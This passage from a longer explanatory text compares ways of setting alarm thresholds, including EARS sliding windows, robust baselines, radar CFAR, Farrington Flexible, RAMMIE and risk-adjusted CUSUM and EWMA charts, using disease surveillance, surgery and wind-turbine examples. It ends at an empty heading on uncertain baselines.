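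C2's limit on any day is C1's limit from two days earlier, so the guard band postpones the problem by two days. If the clinic kept seeing 17 patients a day, C2 would raise an alarm on day 12 as well, but on day 13 its limit would reach 18.7 and the alarms would stop. This is the beginning of absorption, in which a lasting change becomes part of the baseline. The guard band also makes C2's mean six days out of date during a steady seasonal rise, compared with four for C1.

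C3 adds up smaller excesses over three days. For each day it takes the amount by which C2 exceeds 1, counts any negative result as zero, and raises an alarm if the total is above 2:

$$C_3(t) = \sum_{i=t-2}^{t} \max\left(0,\; C_2(i) - 1\right).$$

Three days in a row at 1.8 standard deviations above the baseline would contribute 0.8 each, and the total of 2.4 would raise an alarm even though no single day comes close to the C2 threshold.

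With this sum alone, one very high day could keep the alarm going for two more days after counts had returned to normal. *R code for Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) and negative binomial cusum* (2008), which Watkins and colleagues published with their study, contains two safeguards. It leaves out earlier days that exceeded the alarm level by themselves, and it sets C3 to zero if today's count is no higher than the baseline mean. Colyer and colleagues tried similar cumulative alerts in Peel and rejected them because some went off on days with below-average counts, which the second safeguard would have prevented.

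### Adapting the window to the data

EARS needs further adjustment when events are rare. If a clinic has had no cases of a rash for seven days, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The R code replaces a standard deviation of zero with 0.2, but a single case is then five standard deviations above the mean and raises an alarm. Tokars and colleagues instead tested a minimum standard deviation of 1, so it would take four cases to pass a threshold of three standard deviations.

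Weekends cause a different problem. A seven-day window contains each day of the week once, so its mean does not vary with the day of the week, but a busy Monday and a quiet Sunday are compared with the same average. In the military data, each weekday accounted for 16% to 21% of the week's visits and each weekend day for 3% or 4%. Suppose a clinic sees exactly 20 patients each weekday and four each weekend day. Its seven-day mean is 15.4 and its standard deviation is 7.8, entirely because of the difference between weekdays and weekends. The C1 limit is nearly 39, so a Saturday with 35 patients, almost nine times the usual number, would raise no alarm.

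BioSense dealt with this by using a variant called W2, which keeps separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, so a Saturday's count is compared only with those from other weekend days. The drawback is that the weekend baseline includes older data, since it takes more than three weeks to collect seven weekend days. Tokars and colleagues found that the separation helped in the military clinics but slightly reduced detection in hospital emergency departments, which were about as busy at weekends as on weekdays.

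EARS needs little past data, which made it attractive well beyond the United States. Beijing set up an influenza surveillance system in 2007 and, during its first season, applied EARS to reports from 153 hospitals. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2009), in *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China*, recommend it for developing countries whose systems are too new for methods that need detailed past data. *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance* (2014) gives the same reason for using EARS in rural Hubei, China, where the system had less than two years of records.

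A long history is also less useful when something has disrupted it, as the COVID-19 pandemic did to Brazil's years of primary care records. Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues (2025), in *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, therefore applied C1 and C2 to weekly visits for dengue-like illness across 5,570 municipalities. They tried eight-week and 12-week windows, and based their main results on C2 with a 12-week window and an α of 0.001 to minimise false positives. RDocumentation, an online manual for the statistical language R, attributes the same α for C1 and C2 to the CDC.

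However, weekly data weaken one of the method's advantages, the recency of its baseline. *Generation of an Etiology Index Based on Confirmed Tissue Diagnosis Data* (2026) describes C1 alarms with a seven-week baseline for diseases of American pigs. During a steady seasonal rise, the mean of that baseline is four weeks behind, compared with four days for the original seven-day version.

### Baselines that resist outliers

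A single high reading caused the clinic's missed alarm on day 11. A guard band helps only while that reading is recent, and a typing error can raise the limit far more. If a clerk had entered 160 instead of 16 for day 10, C1's limit on day 11 would have been about 201, and it would have stayed near that level for a week.

The median, the middle value of the ordered readings, is much harder to distort. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed readings. The window for day 11 contains 12, 9, 11, 13, 10, 12 and 16. Its median is 12 and its median absolute deviation is 1, so with *k* = 3 the limit is 12 + 3 × 1.48, or about 16.4. The count of 17 now raises an alarm even without a guard band, and the limit would be the same if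 the 16 had been a 160.

This resistance has a limit, because the median of seven readings changes sharply once four of them are high. It also delays the adjustment to a real and permanent rise, since a median baseline hardly moves for the first few days and then jumps to the new level. A percentile baseline behaves similarly. The 75th percentile, for example, is the value that three-quarters of the readings do not exceed, and it stays close to normal as long as clearly fewer than a quarter are abnormal.

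A threshold can also follow recent data without a window. In *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026), the threshold rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each quiet reading. If the target is an alarm on 1% of readings, each alarm raises the threshold 99 times as far as a quiet reading lowers it, so the two movements balance when one reading in 100 triggers an alarm. The rule needs almost no memory and makes no assumption about the distribution of readings, but the threshold moves in response to a lasting fault just as it does to a harmless change.

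### The same idea in radar and seismology

Radar engineers use moving limits because rain, waves and the ground reflect radio pulses, just as targets do. A threshold suited to a calm sea would fill the screen with false targets in a storm. Engineers therefore use constant false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detectors, which set a separate threshold for each cell. A cell covers a small range of distances, and often a small range of speeds or directions as well.

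In the basic version, the detector averages the power in the surrounding "training" cells and multiplies the average by a constant. It excludes the "guard" cells next to the one under test because a strong target spills energy into them. *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection* (2026) uses this method to find people who are almost motionless, such as someone lying on the floor. For each cell, the detector takes a square of 29 by 29 cells, removes the central nine by nine, and averages the remaining 760.

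A multiple of the mean is enough here because the power of radar noise often follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), on the detection of drones, gives the multiplier for *N* training cells and a chosen false-alarm probability *P*:

$$\alpha = N\left(P^{-1/N} - 1\right).$$

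For a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000, the multiplier is 7.7 with 32 cells and 6.9 with 760, because the average of a smaller sample is more uncertain. For the drones, the researchers used the 75th percentile of the training cells instead of the average, so that energy leaking from a target past the guard cells could not inflate the threshold. This change requires a different multiplier.

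Radar takes its baseline from training cells around the target, read at about the same moment, so a stationary target does not enter its own baseline, however long it stays. The clinic follows one quantity through time and can compare today only with its own past. *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams* (2026) adapts the radar method to this harder case. For a single sensor, one of the paper's detectors skips one block of readings as a guard band and uses the 24th lowest of 32 reference blocks as the baseline.

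Seismologists have a similar problem, because wind, traffic and ocean waves keep the ground moving all the time. Their standard detector compares two moving averages of the strength of that motion. The short-term average covers a second or so and responds quickly to an earthquake, while the long-term average covers perhaps 30 seconds and represents the background. The detector triggers when the ratio of the short-term average to the long-term average exceeds a set value, such as 4.

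If the background averages 10 units, the short-term average must pass 40 to trigger the detector. On a windy day with a background of 30 units, it must pass 120. If an earthquake holds the motion at 60 units, the long-term average climbs from 10 to 15 within three seconds and the ratio falls back to 4, the trigger level, although the shaking has not weakened. Some recorders therefore freeze the long-term average once an event begins, which acts as a guard band for the length of the event. But if the background noise then rises permanently, the recorder may never end the event.

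### Mobile networks and industrial plants

Mobile operators set thresholds for how long a cell, the basic unit of radio coverage, may be inactive before they send an engineer. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) examines ten days of data from 10,648 cells in South Asia. Cells were inactive for an average of 9.6 minutes in the ninth hour of the day, but for less than 0.4 minutes in each hour from the twelfth to the eighteenth. A single threshold is unlikely to suit both periods.

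The researchers derived a threshold for each period from the 75th percentile of inactive time. They then halved it in the evening, when failures affect more customers, and raised it by a quarter at off-peak times. These adjustments to the percentile, which describes normal inactivity, account for the consequences of a failure, much as the limits in a chemical plant do. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the thresholds and retrained it daily to keep up with changes in traffic.

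The network's predictions had a 42% smaller average error than fixed thresholds. That error was measured against thresholds set by the researchers' own percentile rule, because no record existed of the thresholds that would have caught real faults. The result shows that the network learned the rule, but not whether the rule finds more faults. The network was less accurate at predicting thresholds for how often a cell may switch on and off. For these, the researchers recommend a simpler method for immediate use, a percentile of the last seven days' data, recalculated daily.

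In an industrial plant, an alarm limit that adjusts automatically could adapt to a fault instead of triggering an alarm. Asaadi, Aslanseefat and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Design of Alarm Systems in Industrial Processes*, try to prevent this by comparing recent readings with a fixed set of older, fault-free data. They monitored the flow into a tank with a window of 200 readings, which moved forward 65 readings at a time. At each step they measured how far the distribution of readings in the window differed from that of the fault-free data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.20, the system kept the existing threshold. Between 0.20 and 0.45, it treated the difference as a harmless shift and adjusted the threshold. Above 0.45, it treated the difference as a fault.

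This prevents the limit from following a large, sudden failure. But the system distinguishes harmless shifts from faults only by their size, not their cause. A small leak could fall in the middle range and lead to a new threshold, while a planned change in production could exceed 0.45 and count as a fault, so a person still has to answer Regier's questions.

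## The case for predicting normal variation

A third approach uses known causes of change, such as the season or the load on a machine, to set the threshold. The monitor predicts each reading from these causes and checks only the residual, which is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. An alarm means that the known causes do not explain the reading.

In the emergency department that is busier in winter, a seasonal term would set the upper limit at 242 in July and 302 in January. Unlike a sliding window's limit, this one rises in late autumn before this year's patient counts do, and a two-week outbreak in July does not raise it.

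### Farrington Flexible

England and Wales have used this approach to look for outbreaks since the early 1990s, with a method devised by the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues. Each week a program compares laboratory reports of more than 3,300 organisms with their expected levels. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, 2012) found that the original method raised too many false alarms and proposed the changes that led to the current version, Farrington Flexible.

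The method fits a regression to about five years of weekly counts:

$$\log \mu_i = \theta + \beta t_i + \delta_{j(t_i)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_i) = \phi\,\mu_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the count in week $t_i$ and $\mu_i$ is the expected count. The term θ sets the overall level, and β describes a steady rise or fall over the years. The seasonal term δ takes one of ten values, one for the seven weeks centred on the current calendar week and one for each of nine five-week periods. Because the equation predicts a logarithm, the effects multiply, so a seasonal value of 0.69 doubles the expected count. The factor φ, which is never below 1, lets counts vary more than they would if every case arose independently.

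Past outbreaks can distort this baseline, just as they distort a sliding window. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, show this distortion in C1 after a 2011 salmonella outbreak in Germany. In their software, Farrington Flexible leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline by default, as a guard band.

For older outbreaks, the method reduces the weight of suspicious weeks. After a first fit, it calculates how far each past count lies above its expected value, using a scaled measure called the Anscombe residual, *s*, which behaves roughly like a number of standard deviations. It then refits the model with weights

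$$w_i \propto \begin{cases} 1/s_i^{2} & \text{if } s_i > 2.58,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A week with a residual of 4 therefore counts for one-sixteenth as much as an ordinary week.

The original method applied this reduction to any residual above 1, a level that about one ordinary week in six exceeds by chance. Discounting so many ordinary high weeks made the past look less variable than it was and set the limit too low. Only about one ordinary week in 200 exceeds the new version's threshold of 2.58. The original also used just seven weeks from each past year, while the new version uses the whole year.

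Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) tested the changes in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. They split 20 years of real counts into ordinary variation and apparent outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and recombined the two, so that they knew where the outbreaks were. The false-alarm rate fell from 1.63% of outbreak-free weeks to under 0.9%. The share of outbreaks detected also fell, from 57% to 51% in the version adopted by Public Health England, the health agency at the time. Enki and colleagues considered the trade-off worthwhile because false alarms had been the old method's main practical weakness.

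To decide whether this week's count is unusual, the method predicts the expected count $\hat\mu_0$ and sets an upper limit *U* that an ordinary count should exceed only once in 200 weeks. The limit comes from a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts that vary more than independent events do. The method then calculates an exceedance score:

$$X = \frac{y_0 - \hat\mu_0}{U - \hat\mu_0}.$$

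A score of 1 or more flags the organism. If the expected count is 20 and φ is 2, the limit is 39, so a count of 45 scores 25/19, or about 1.3. Epidemiologists can also use the scores to rank the week's flagged organisms and start with the largest excess. Very rare organisms stay off the list unless at least five cases have occurred in four weeks.

These predictions require past data, which a new disease lacks. In November 2025, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over from Public Health England in 2021, still listed "No baseline" for COVID-19-like illness in its *GP in hours bulletin 2025 week 47* (2025). For an old disease, more years of data are not always better. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against extending the baseline further back, because the way health services collect and report cases changes over time.

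### RAMMIE and daily counts

A weekly total contains every day of the week, so Farrington Flexible needs no weekday term. Public Health England developed a separate method, RAMMIE ("rising activity, multilevel mixed effects, indicator emphasis"), for daily data on symptoms. These data come from family doctors, emergency departments and a telephone advice line before a laboratory has confirmed a cause. According to *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, RAMMIE analysed more than 12,000 series every day.

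Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give a simplified form of the model for a single series. With $\mu_t$ as the expected count on day *t*, it is

$$\ln \mu_t = \ln N_t + \sum_{i=1}^{7}\beta_i D_{it} + \sum_{j=1}^{12}\alpha_j M_{jt} + \gamma H_t.$$

The *D* terms indicate the day of the week, the *M* terms the month, and *H* a public holiday. $N_t$ adjusts for the volume of data, which *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* describes as the number of registered patients or the day's total activity, depending on the service. If a tenth of surgeries fail to report, the expected count falls too, so the missing reports do not hide a real increase. The full model also estimates local, regional and national levels together.

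Suppose a telephone line usually receives 100 calls a day about coughs, and calls rise by 20% on Mondays and by 30% in January. The expected count for a Monday in January is 100 × 1.2 × 1.3, or 156. If that Monday is a public holiday, when surgeries are closed and calls double, the expected count is 312. Without an adjustment for holidays, every such day would set off a false alarm.

RAMMIE raises an alarm when a count is more than about three standard deviations above the expected value. *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data during air pollution* describes the two baselines RAMMIE uses. A threshold based on the previous two years shows whether activity is unusual for the time of year, and one based on the previous two weeks shows whether it has recently jumped. In a bad influenza season, the two-year alarm might continue for weeks, while the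 two-week alarm would end once cases stopped rising.

The standard model has no term for a long-term trend, which can cause false alarms. In the 2019 comparison, a simulated series modelled on bronchitis grew by about 20% a year. RAMMIE's expected count lagged behind the growth, so ordinary days looked like excesses. Adding a linear trend made false alarms much rarer with little effect on detection. In a shrinking series, omitting the trend would leave the expected count too high and hide outbreaks.

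Simms, Charlett and colleagues, several of whom work at UKHSA, confirm in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (2025) that the agency still runs Farrington Flexible every week. RAMMIE's current role is less certain. UKHSA still compares daily symptom counts with seasonal baselines, but it does not name the statistical method in its public description of the emergency department baseline.

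### Which causes belong in the model

Season and weekday are easy to include in a prediction because the calendar is known in advance and an outbreak cannot alter it. Other causes of variation are harder to include. Salmon and colleagues discuss weekly German reports of campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Humidity tracks the case numbers closely and partly explains an excess in 2007. Reports rose again in 2011, during an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, when doctors were testing more patients with stomach illness for many infections.

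One model that Salmon and colleagues demonstrate includes humidity over the previous four weeks, reporting changes around Christmas and New Year, and a special term for ten weeks of 2011. The humidity term raises the alarm limit in humid weather, which helps if the aim is to find contaminated food. But a hospital planning its beds would want to know about people who fall ill in a humid summer, because they are just as ill as any others.

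The term for 2011 absorbs everything unusual about those ten weeks, including any real campylobacter outbreak. Adjusting for the number of tests would have been better, but the German system recorded only positive results.

### Patients with different risks

The main known cause of variation in surgical outcomes is the patient. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) therefore compared the outcome of each heart operation with the patient's risk of death as predicted beforehand.

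Suppose one patient has a predicted risk of death of 2% and another has a risk of 30%. The simplest way to compare outcomes with predictions is to score a death as 1 and a survival as 0, then subtract the predicted risk. The difference, called the residual, is 0.98 if the low-risk patient dies and 0.70 if the high-risk patient dies. If they survive, the residuals are −0.02 for the low-risk patient and −0.30 for the high-risk patient.

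Steiner and colleagues used a score that asks how much better a particular kind of deterioration would explain the outcome. Suppose the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. For the low-risk patient, the odds go from 2:98 to 4:98, which raises the risk from 2% to 3.9%. A death is then 1.96 times as likely as before, and the score is the natural logarithm of 1.96, or 0.67. For the high-risk patient, the odds go from 30:70 to 60:70 and the risk from 30% to 46%. In general, for a predicted risk *p*,

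$$W = \begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{2}{1+p} & \text{if the patient dies,}\\[2ex] -\ln(1+p) & \text{if the patient survives.}\end{cases}$$

| Predicted risk | Score for a death | Score for a survival | Survivals needed to offset one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.67 | −0.02 | 34 |
| 30% | +0.43 | −0.26 | 2 |

The chart adds up the scores from one patient to the next and signals when the total is high enough.

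This adjustment matters most when a surgeon's patients change. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients have a 2% risk of death and ten have a 30% risk. The expected number of deaths is 4.8, and an unadjusted limit set three standard deviations above that is about 10.7. If the surgeon accepts more difficult cases and the mix becomes 50 and 50, the expected number rises to 16, and the unadjusted chart raises an alarm about normal results. If the surgeon instead takes only low-risk patients, two deaths are expected, and eight deaths would be four times the expected number but still below the old limit.

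The results depend on the predicted risks. If surgery has improved since researchers fitted the risk model, the model may predict a 4% risk of death for patients whose risk under good care is now 2%. A surgeon whose patients die twice as often as they should would then look average. The model should use only what was known before the operation. If it adjusted for heavy bleeding during surgery, a surgeon who caused the bleeding would get credit for a difficult case.

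### Wind turbines

Engineers face a similar problem with machines that work in changing conditions. *Data-driven online monitoring of wind turbines* (Kenbeek, Kapodistria and Di Bucchianico, 2016) examines a turbine whose main generator failed in December 2014. Standard practice was to compare vibration with fixed thresholds, although vibration also depends on the wind. Temperatures had no thresholds.

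Their method adds one step to the Shewhart chart. They used the baseline period to fit a regression that predicts the reading from the operating conditions, then set the control limits on the residuals instead of the readings.

The simplest of their models predicts the temperature inside the nacelle, the housing at the top of the tower, from the temperature outside:

$$\text{nacelle temperature} = 7.55 + 0.946 \times \text{outside temperature}.$$

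The limits on the residual are fixed at about −3.3 and +3.2 degrees, so the limits on the nacelle temperature itself change with the outside temperature. When it is 10 °C outside, the predicted nacelle temperature is 17.0 °C and the upper limit is 20.2 °C. When it is 20 °C outside, the prediction is 26.5 °C and the upper limit is 29.6 °C. A nacelle at 25 °C is therefore above the upper limit on the cooler day but normal on the warmer one.

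Over the whole record, 7% of nacelle readings were outside the limits, compared with about 0.25% expected from a healthy turbine. So were 12% of generator temperature readings, mostly in the period before the failure. The vibration model also flagged readings that were unusually low for the conditions, which the fixed thresholds could not do.

Kenbeek and colleagues examined a single turbine that they already knew had failed, and they had no rule for how many warnings should prompt action. The baseline ran from June to October, so it included little cold weather. That probably does not explain most of the nacelle warnings, which came at moderate temperatures. However, the researchers chose the end of the baseline to maximise the correlation between the two temperatures. Choosing the best-fitting period tends to make the limits too narrow and later warnings too frequent.

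A subtler problem is that the generator model uses the temperatures of the gearbox and a bearing as predictors, and a fault in the generator could heat those parts too. If both became 10 degrees hotter, the model's coefficients would raise the predicted generator temperature by about 24 degrees, which is as large as the gap between the prediction and the upper limit. A generator running 24 degrees too hot would then show no residual. Wind speed and outside temperature are safer predictors, since no fault in the turbine can change them.

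### Baselines after the pandemic

All of these models assume that the past is a guide to the present, an assumption that COVID-19 broke for disease surveillance in 2020. Simms and colleagues write that Farrington Flexible was "of limited use" for tracking the virus because events moved so quickly. For daily reports on 316 local authorities in England, they replaced its five years of data with a sliding window of 42 days, from 15 to 56 days before the current date, which left a guard band of two weeks. They kept the regression's trend and down-weighting but replaced its seasonal term with a weekday one.

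They also adjusted for the number of tests, which seemed an obvious cause to include. In March 2021, secondary school pupils began regular rapid testing, and the number of tests rose sharply. Suppose an authority usually finds 100 cases in 10,000 tests a day. With mass testing of mostly healthy children, it finds 110 in 20,000, or 0.55%. If testing then falls back to 10,000, a model based on the mass-testing period predicts 55 cases, and the usual 100 look like an outbreak. Something similar happened across England, and more authorities received a red rating. The agency removed the adjustment and went back to plain case counts. False red ratings could misdirect extra testing and contact tracing, since in late summer 2020 the agency had given red areas priority for both. Simms and colleagues could not measure how many real rises the system caught, because nobody had an independent record of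 them.

Other diseases were affected as well. van Deursen, Raven and colleagues (2025), in *A "Pandemic-Proof" Methodology for Outbreak Detection Adapted From COVID-19's Impact on Notifications*, found that reports of ten of 25 notifiable diseases in the Netherlands fell significantly. The thresholds they studied use the same month and its two neighbours from the previous five years:

$$\text{limit} = \text{mean} + 1.96\sqrt{\text{SD}^2 + \text{SE}^2},$$

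where SD is the standard deviation of those 15 counts and SE is the standard error of their mean.

Leaving the pandemic years in the baseline can cause either missed outbreaks or false alarms. Suppose a disease normally produces 50 reports a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the pandemic reduced the monthly count to 5. The normal limit is about 60. With two pandemic years in the baseline, the mean falls to 32, but the standard deviation rises to 23 and the limit to 79, so an outbreak that produces 70 reports in a month raises no alarm. With four pandemic years, the limit drops to about 52, and roughly one ordinary month in three triggers a false alarm.

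van Deursen and colleagues tried three corrections. They treated the affected months as missing, filled them with the last value from before the pandemic, or filled them with the earlier moving average. The three gave similar thresholds, all noticeably different from the uncorrected ones. The researchers have yet to test which works best for finding outbreaks. Their data also argue against one cut-off date for every disease. Malaria reports were close to normal by 2021, whereas whooping cough was still at about a third of its earlier level between September 2022 and the end of 2023.

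Leaving the pandemic out is common. UKHSA's *Acute respiratory infections daily emergency department attendances baseline* (2025) uses data since April 2018 but excludes the pandemic period, leaving less than two years of pre-pandemic data. *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye* omits the 2020/21 and 2021/22 seasons. Almost no influenza tests were positive in 2020/21, mainly because, according to the study, laboratories and surveillance staff had been diverted to COVID-19, so the low counts were a poor record of how much influenza there was.

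Omitting those years works well if the old pattern returns, but in Taiwan it had not fully returned by 2024. Hospital cases of enterovirus, a common childhood infection, averaged 165 a week before the pandemic, 28 during it and 95 in 2023 and 2024, according to *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning*. Against a baseline from before 2020, a rise from 95 to 165 would look normal. The researchers therefore trained their forecasting model only on data since 2023, which gave them just two seasons. In the United States, by contrast, influenza has caused more hospital admissions and peaked earlier than before the pandemic. *Game Over for the Baseline* concludes that three seasons are too few to tell whether this is a temporary resurgence or a lasting change.

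## The case for accumulating evidence over time

Fixed limits, sliding windows and predictive models compare a reading with different things, but most of these monitors judge each reading alone. Supporters of cumulative charts regard that as the real weakness. In the example emergency department, a lasting rise of 14 visits a day, or one standard deviation, takes about six weeks to trigger a Shewhart alarm, because a single day with 214 visits is unremarkable. A nine-day average of 214 is unusual, because the mean of nine readings has a standard deviation of only 4.7, a third of that for a single reading, which puts 214 three standard deviations above normal.

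Nobody knows in advance when a change will start, so nobody knows which days to average. E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. The C3 variant of EARS adds up excesses over three days, but a CUSUM keeps adding for as long as readings stay high.

### How a CUSUM works

The chart needs a reference value, usually the baseline mean, and an allowance, usually half the size of the shift that the monitor should detect quickly. At each new reading, the monitor takes five steps:

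1. Subtract the reference value from the reading.
2. Subtract the allowance.
3. Add the result to a running total.
4. If the total is negative, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, *h*.

If $y_t$ is the reading's distance from the reference in standard deviations and *k* is the allowance in the same units, the total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - k).$$

A second total, with the signs reversed, watches for falls.

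Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. For the emergency department, these make the allowance 7 visits and the limit 70, so each day adds the number of visits minus 207. The counts below are rescaled from simulated readings in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook. The mean of those readings rises partway through by 1.3 standard deviations, which for the emergency department is a rise from 200 to about 218 visits a day, starting on day 6.

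| Day | Visits | Visits minus 207 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 230 | +23 | 23 |
| 3 | 187 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 200 | −7 | 0 |
| 5 | 207 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 227 | +20 | 20 |
| 7 | 226 | +19 | 39 |
| 8 | 226 | +19 | 58 |
| 9 | 216 | +9 | 67 |
| 10 | 220 | +13 | 80 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the rise. A Shewhart chart with its upper limit at 242 never signals, and the highest single count, 230, occurs before the rise. The total also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero on day 5, so the rise probably began on day 6, and the average count since then, 223, estimates the new level.

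The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. On average, each reading lowers the total by half a standard deviation before a change and raises it by half a standard deviation after a rise of one standard deviation. After such a rise, the total therefore takes about ten readings to reach 5 standard deviations.

The floor at zero keeps a quiet period from delaying the detection of a later change. Without it, 30 ordinary days would take the department's total to about −210. A rise of 14 visits a day would then take about 40 days to bring the total up to 70.

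The choice of half the shift as the allowance comes from a likelihood ratio. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of how much better a shift of δ standard deviations explains a reading than no shift does is

$$\log\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)} = \delta\left(y - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

A CUSUM is a running total of this evidence. Steiner and colleagues scored deaths and survivals after heart surgery on the same principle.

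### Faster detection with fewer false alarms

According to the textbook chapter, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 averages 465 readings between false alarms, compared with 370 for the Shewhart chart. It detects a shift of one standard deviation in an average of 10.4 readings, compared with 44. In the emergency department, this cuts the six-week wait for detection to about ten days.

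The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm. Its last two columns are for the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 on the newest reading.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA, weight 0.2 | EWMA, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
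| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The Shewhart chart detects shifts of three standard deviations or more faster than the CUSUM does, because one extreme reading is enough to trigger it. Many users therefore run both charts, although together they give more false alarms than either chart alone.

Accumulation also makes a chart less vulnerable to stray readings. Dohnal (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Control Charts*, simulated charts that used samples of five readings and were set to average about 500 samples between false alarms. When 6% of readings came from a distribution with 2.5 times the usual standard deviation, the average fell to 87 samples for the Shewhart chart, 186 for an EWMA and 265 for a CUSUM. A CUSUM of sample medians still averaged 430 but took somewhat longer to detect real shifts.

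### The EWMA chart

S. W. Roberts proposed the EWMA chart in 1959. It plots a weighted average of all readings so far, in which older readings count for steadily less:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1}.$$

The average starts at the baseline mean. With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. A weight of 1 would turn the chart back into a Shewhart chart. The control limits are narrower than those for single readings because an average varies less. Once the chart has been running for a while, they settle at

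$$\mu \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}.$$

With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the emergency department's upper limit is about 213.7. In the ten-day example, the average is 203 on day 5, then rises to 208, 211 and 214, passing the limit on day 8. This is two days before the CUSUM signals, but that gap happened by chance in these ten readings. For a shift of one standard deviation, the two charts take almost the same time to signal, on average.

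With a weight of 0.4, an EWMA produces false alarms at the same rate as the Shewhart chart. It detects a shift of three standard deviations equally fast and a shift of one standard deviation more than three times as fast, but it takes slightly longer to detect very large shifts.

An EWMA can also serve as a moving baseline, with the monitor comparing each new reading with the average of the earlier ones. Suppose average daily visits rise permanently from 200 to 214 and λ is 0.2. If the department charts the EWMA against a fixed baseline of 200, the EWMA approaches 214 and stays there, so alarms continue until someone acts. If the EWMA is itself the baseline, the difference between a typical reading and the baseline is 14 on the first day, 11 on the second and less than 5 by the sixth. The rise is therefore easiest to detect on the day it begins, and becomes harder to detect as the baseline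 moves towards the new level.

Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, describe a similar effect in charts of prediction errors. When successive readings resemble each other, engineers often predict each reading from the previous one and chart the error. The first error after a lasting shift contains the whole shift, but later errors are smaller because the predictions already include part of it. If each reading carries over 80% of the previous reading's deviation, a shift of 14 produces an error of 14 once and 2.8 from then on. A Shewhart chart that misses the first error will probably miss the later ones for a long time, but a CUSUM can add them up.

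### The shortest possible delay

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, no other rule has a shorter worst-case detection time than the CUSUM if both average the same number of readings between false alarms. In the worst case, the change comes at the moment, and after the sequence of earlier readings, that delay detection the most. For a CUSUM, this is when the total is zero.

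Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, introduced this measure and proved that the CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by showing that the CUSUM's worst-case delay is exactly the shortest possible at any false-alarm rate the user chooses.

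Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, give a simple approximation for this delay when false alarms are rare:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

Here γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, and *I* is the average evidence each reading provides after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed readings, *I* is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

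A CUSUM's detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Moving a Shewhart chart's limits from three to four standard deviations makes false alarms 43 times rarer, but makes the wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift about 17 times as long. For a CUSUM designed for that shift, the same reduction in false alarms adds only seven or eight readings to the wait.

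These theorems assume that the distribution of readings is known exactly before and after the change, the change is abrupt and lasting, and the readings are independent. An outbreak violates all of these assumptions, since nobody knows its size beforehand, cases build up gradually, and one day's count resembles the next. There are also reasonable alternatives to Lorden's worst-case measure of delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a less pessimistic one, proposed by Moshe Pollak, which still considers the worst time for the change but not the worst earlier readings. The proofs are a good reason to prefer a CUSUM for a small, sudden and lasting shift, but they do not show how to set the baseline.

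### When the baseline is uncertain

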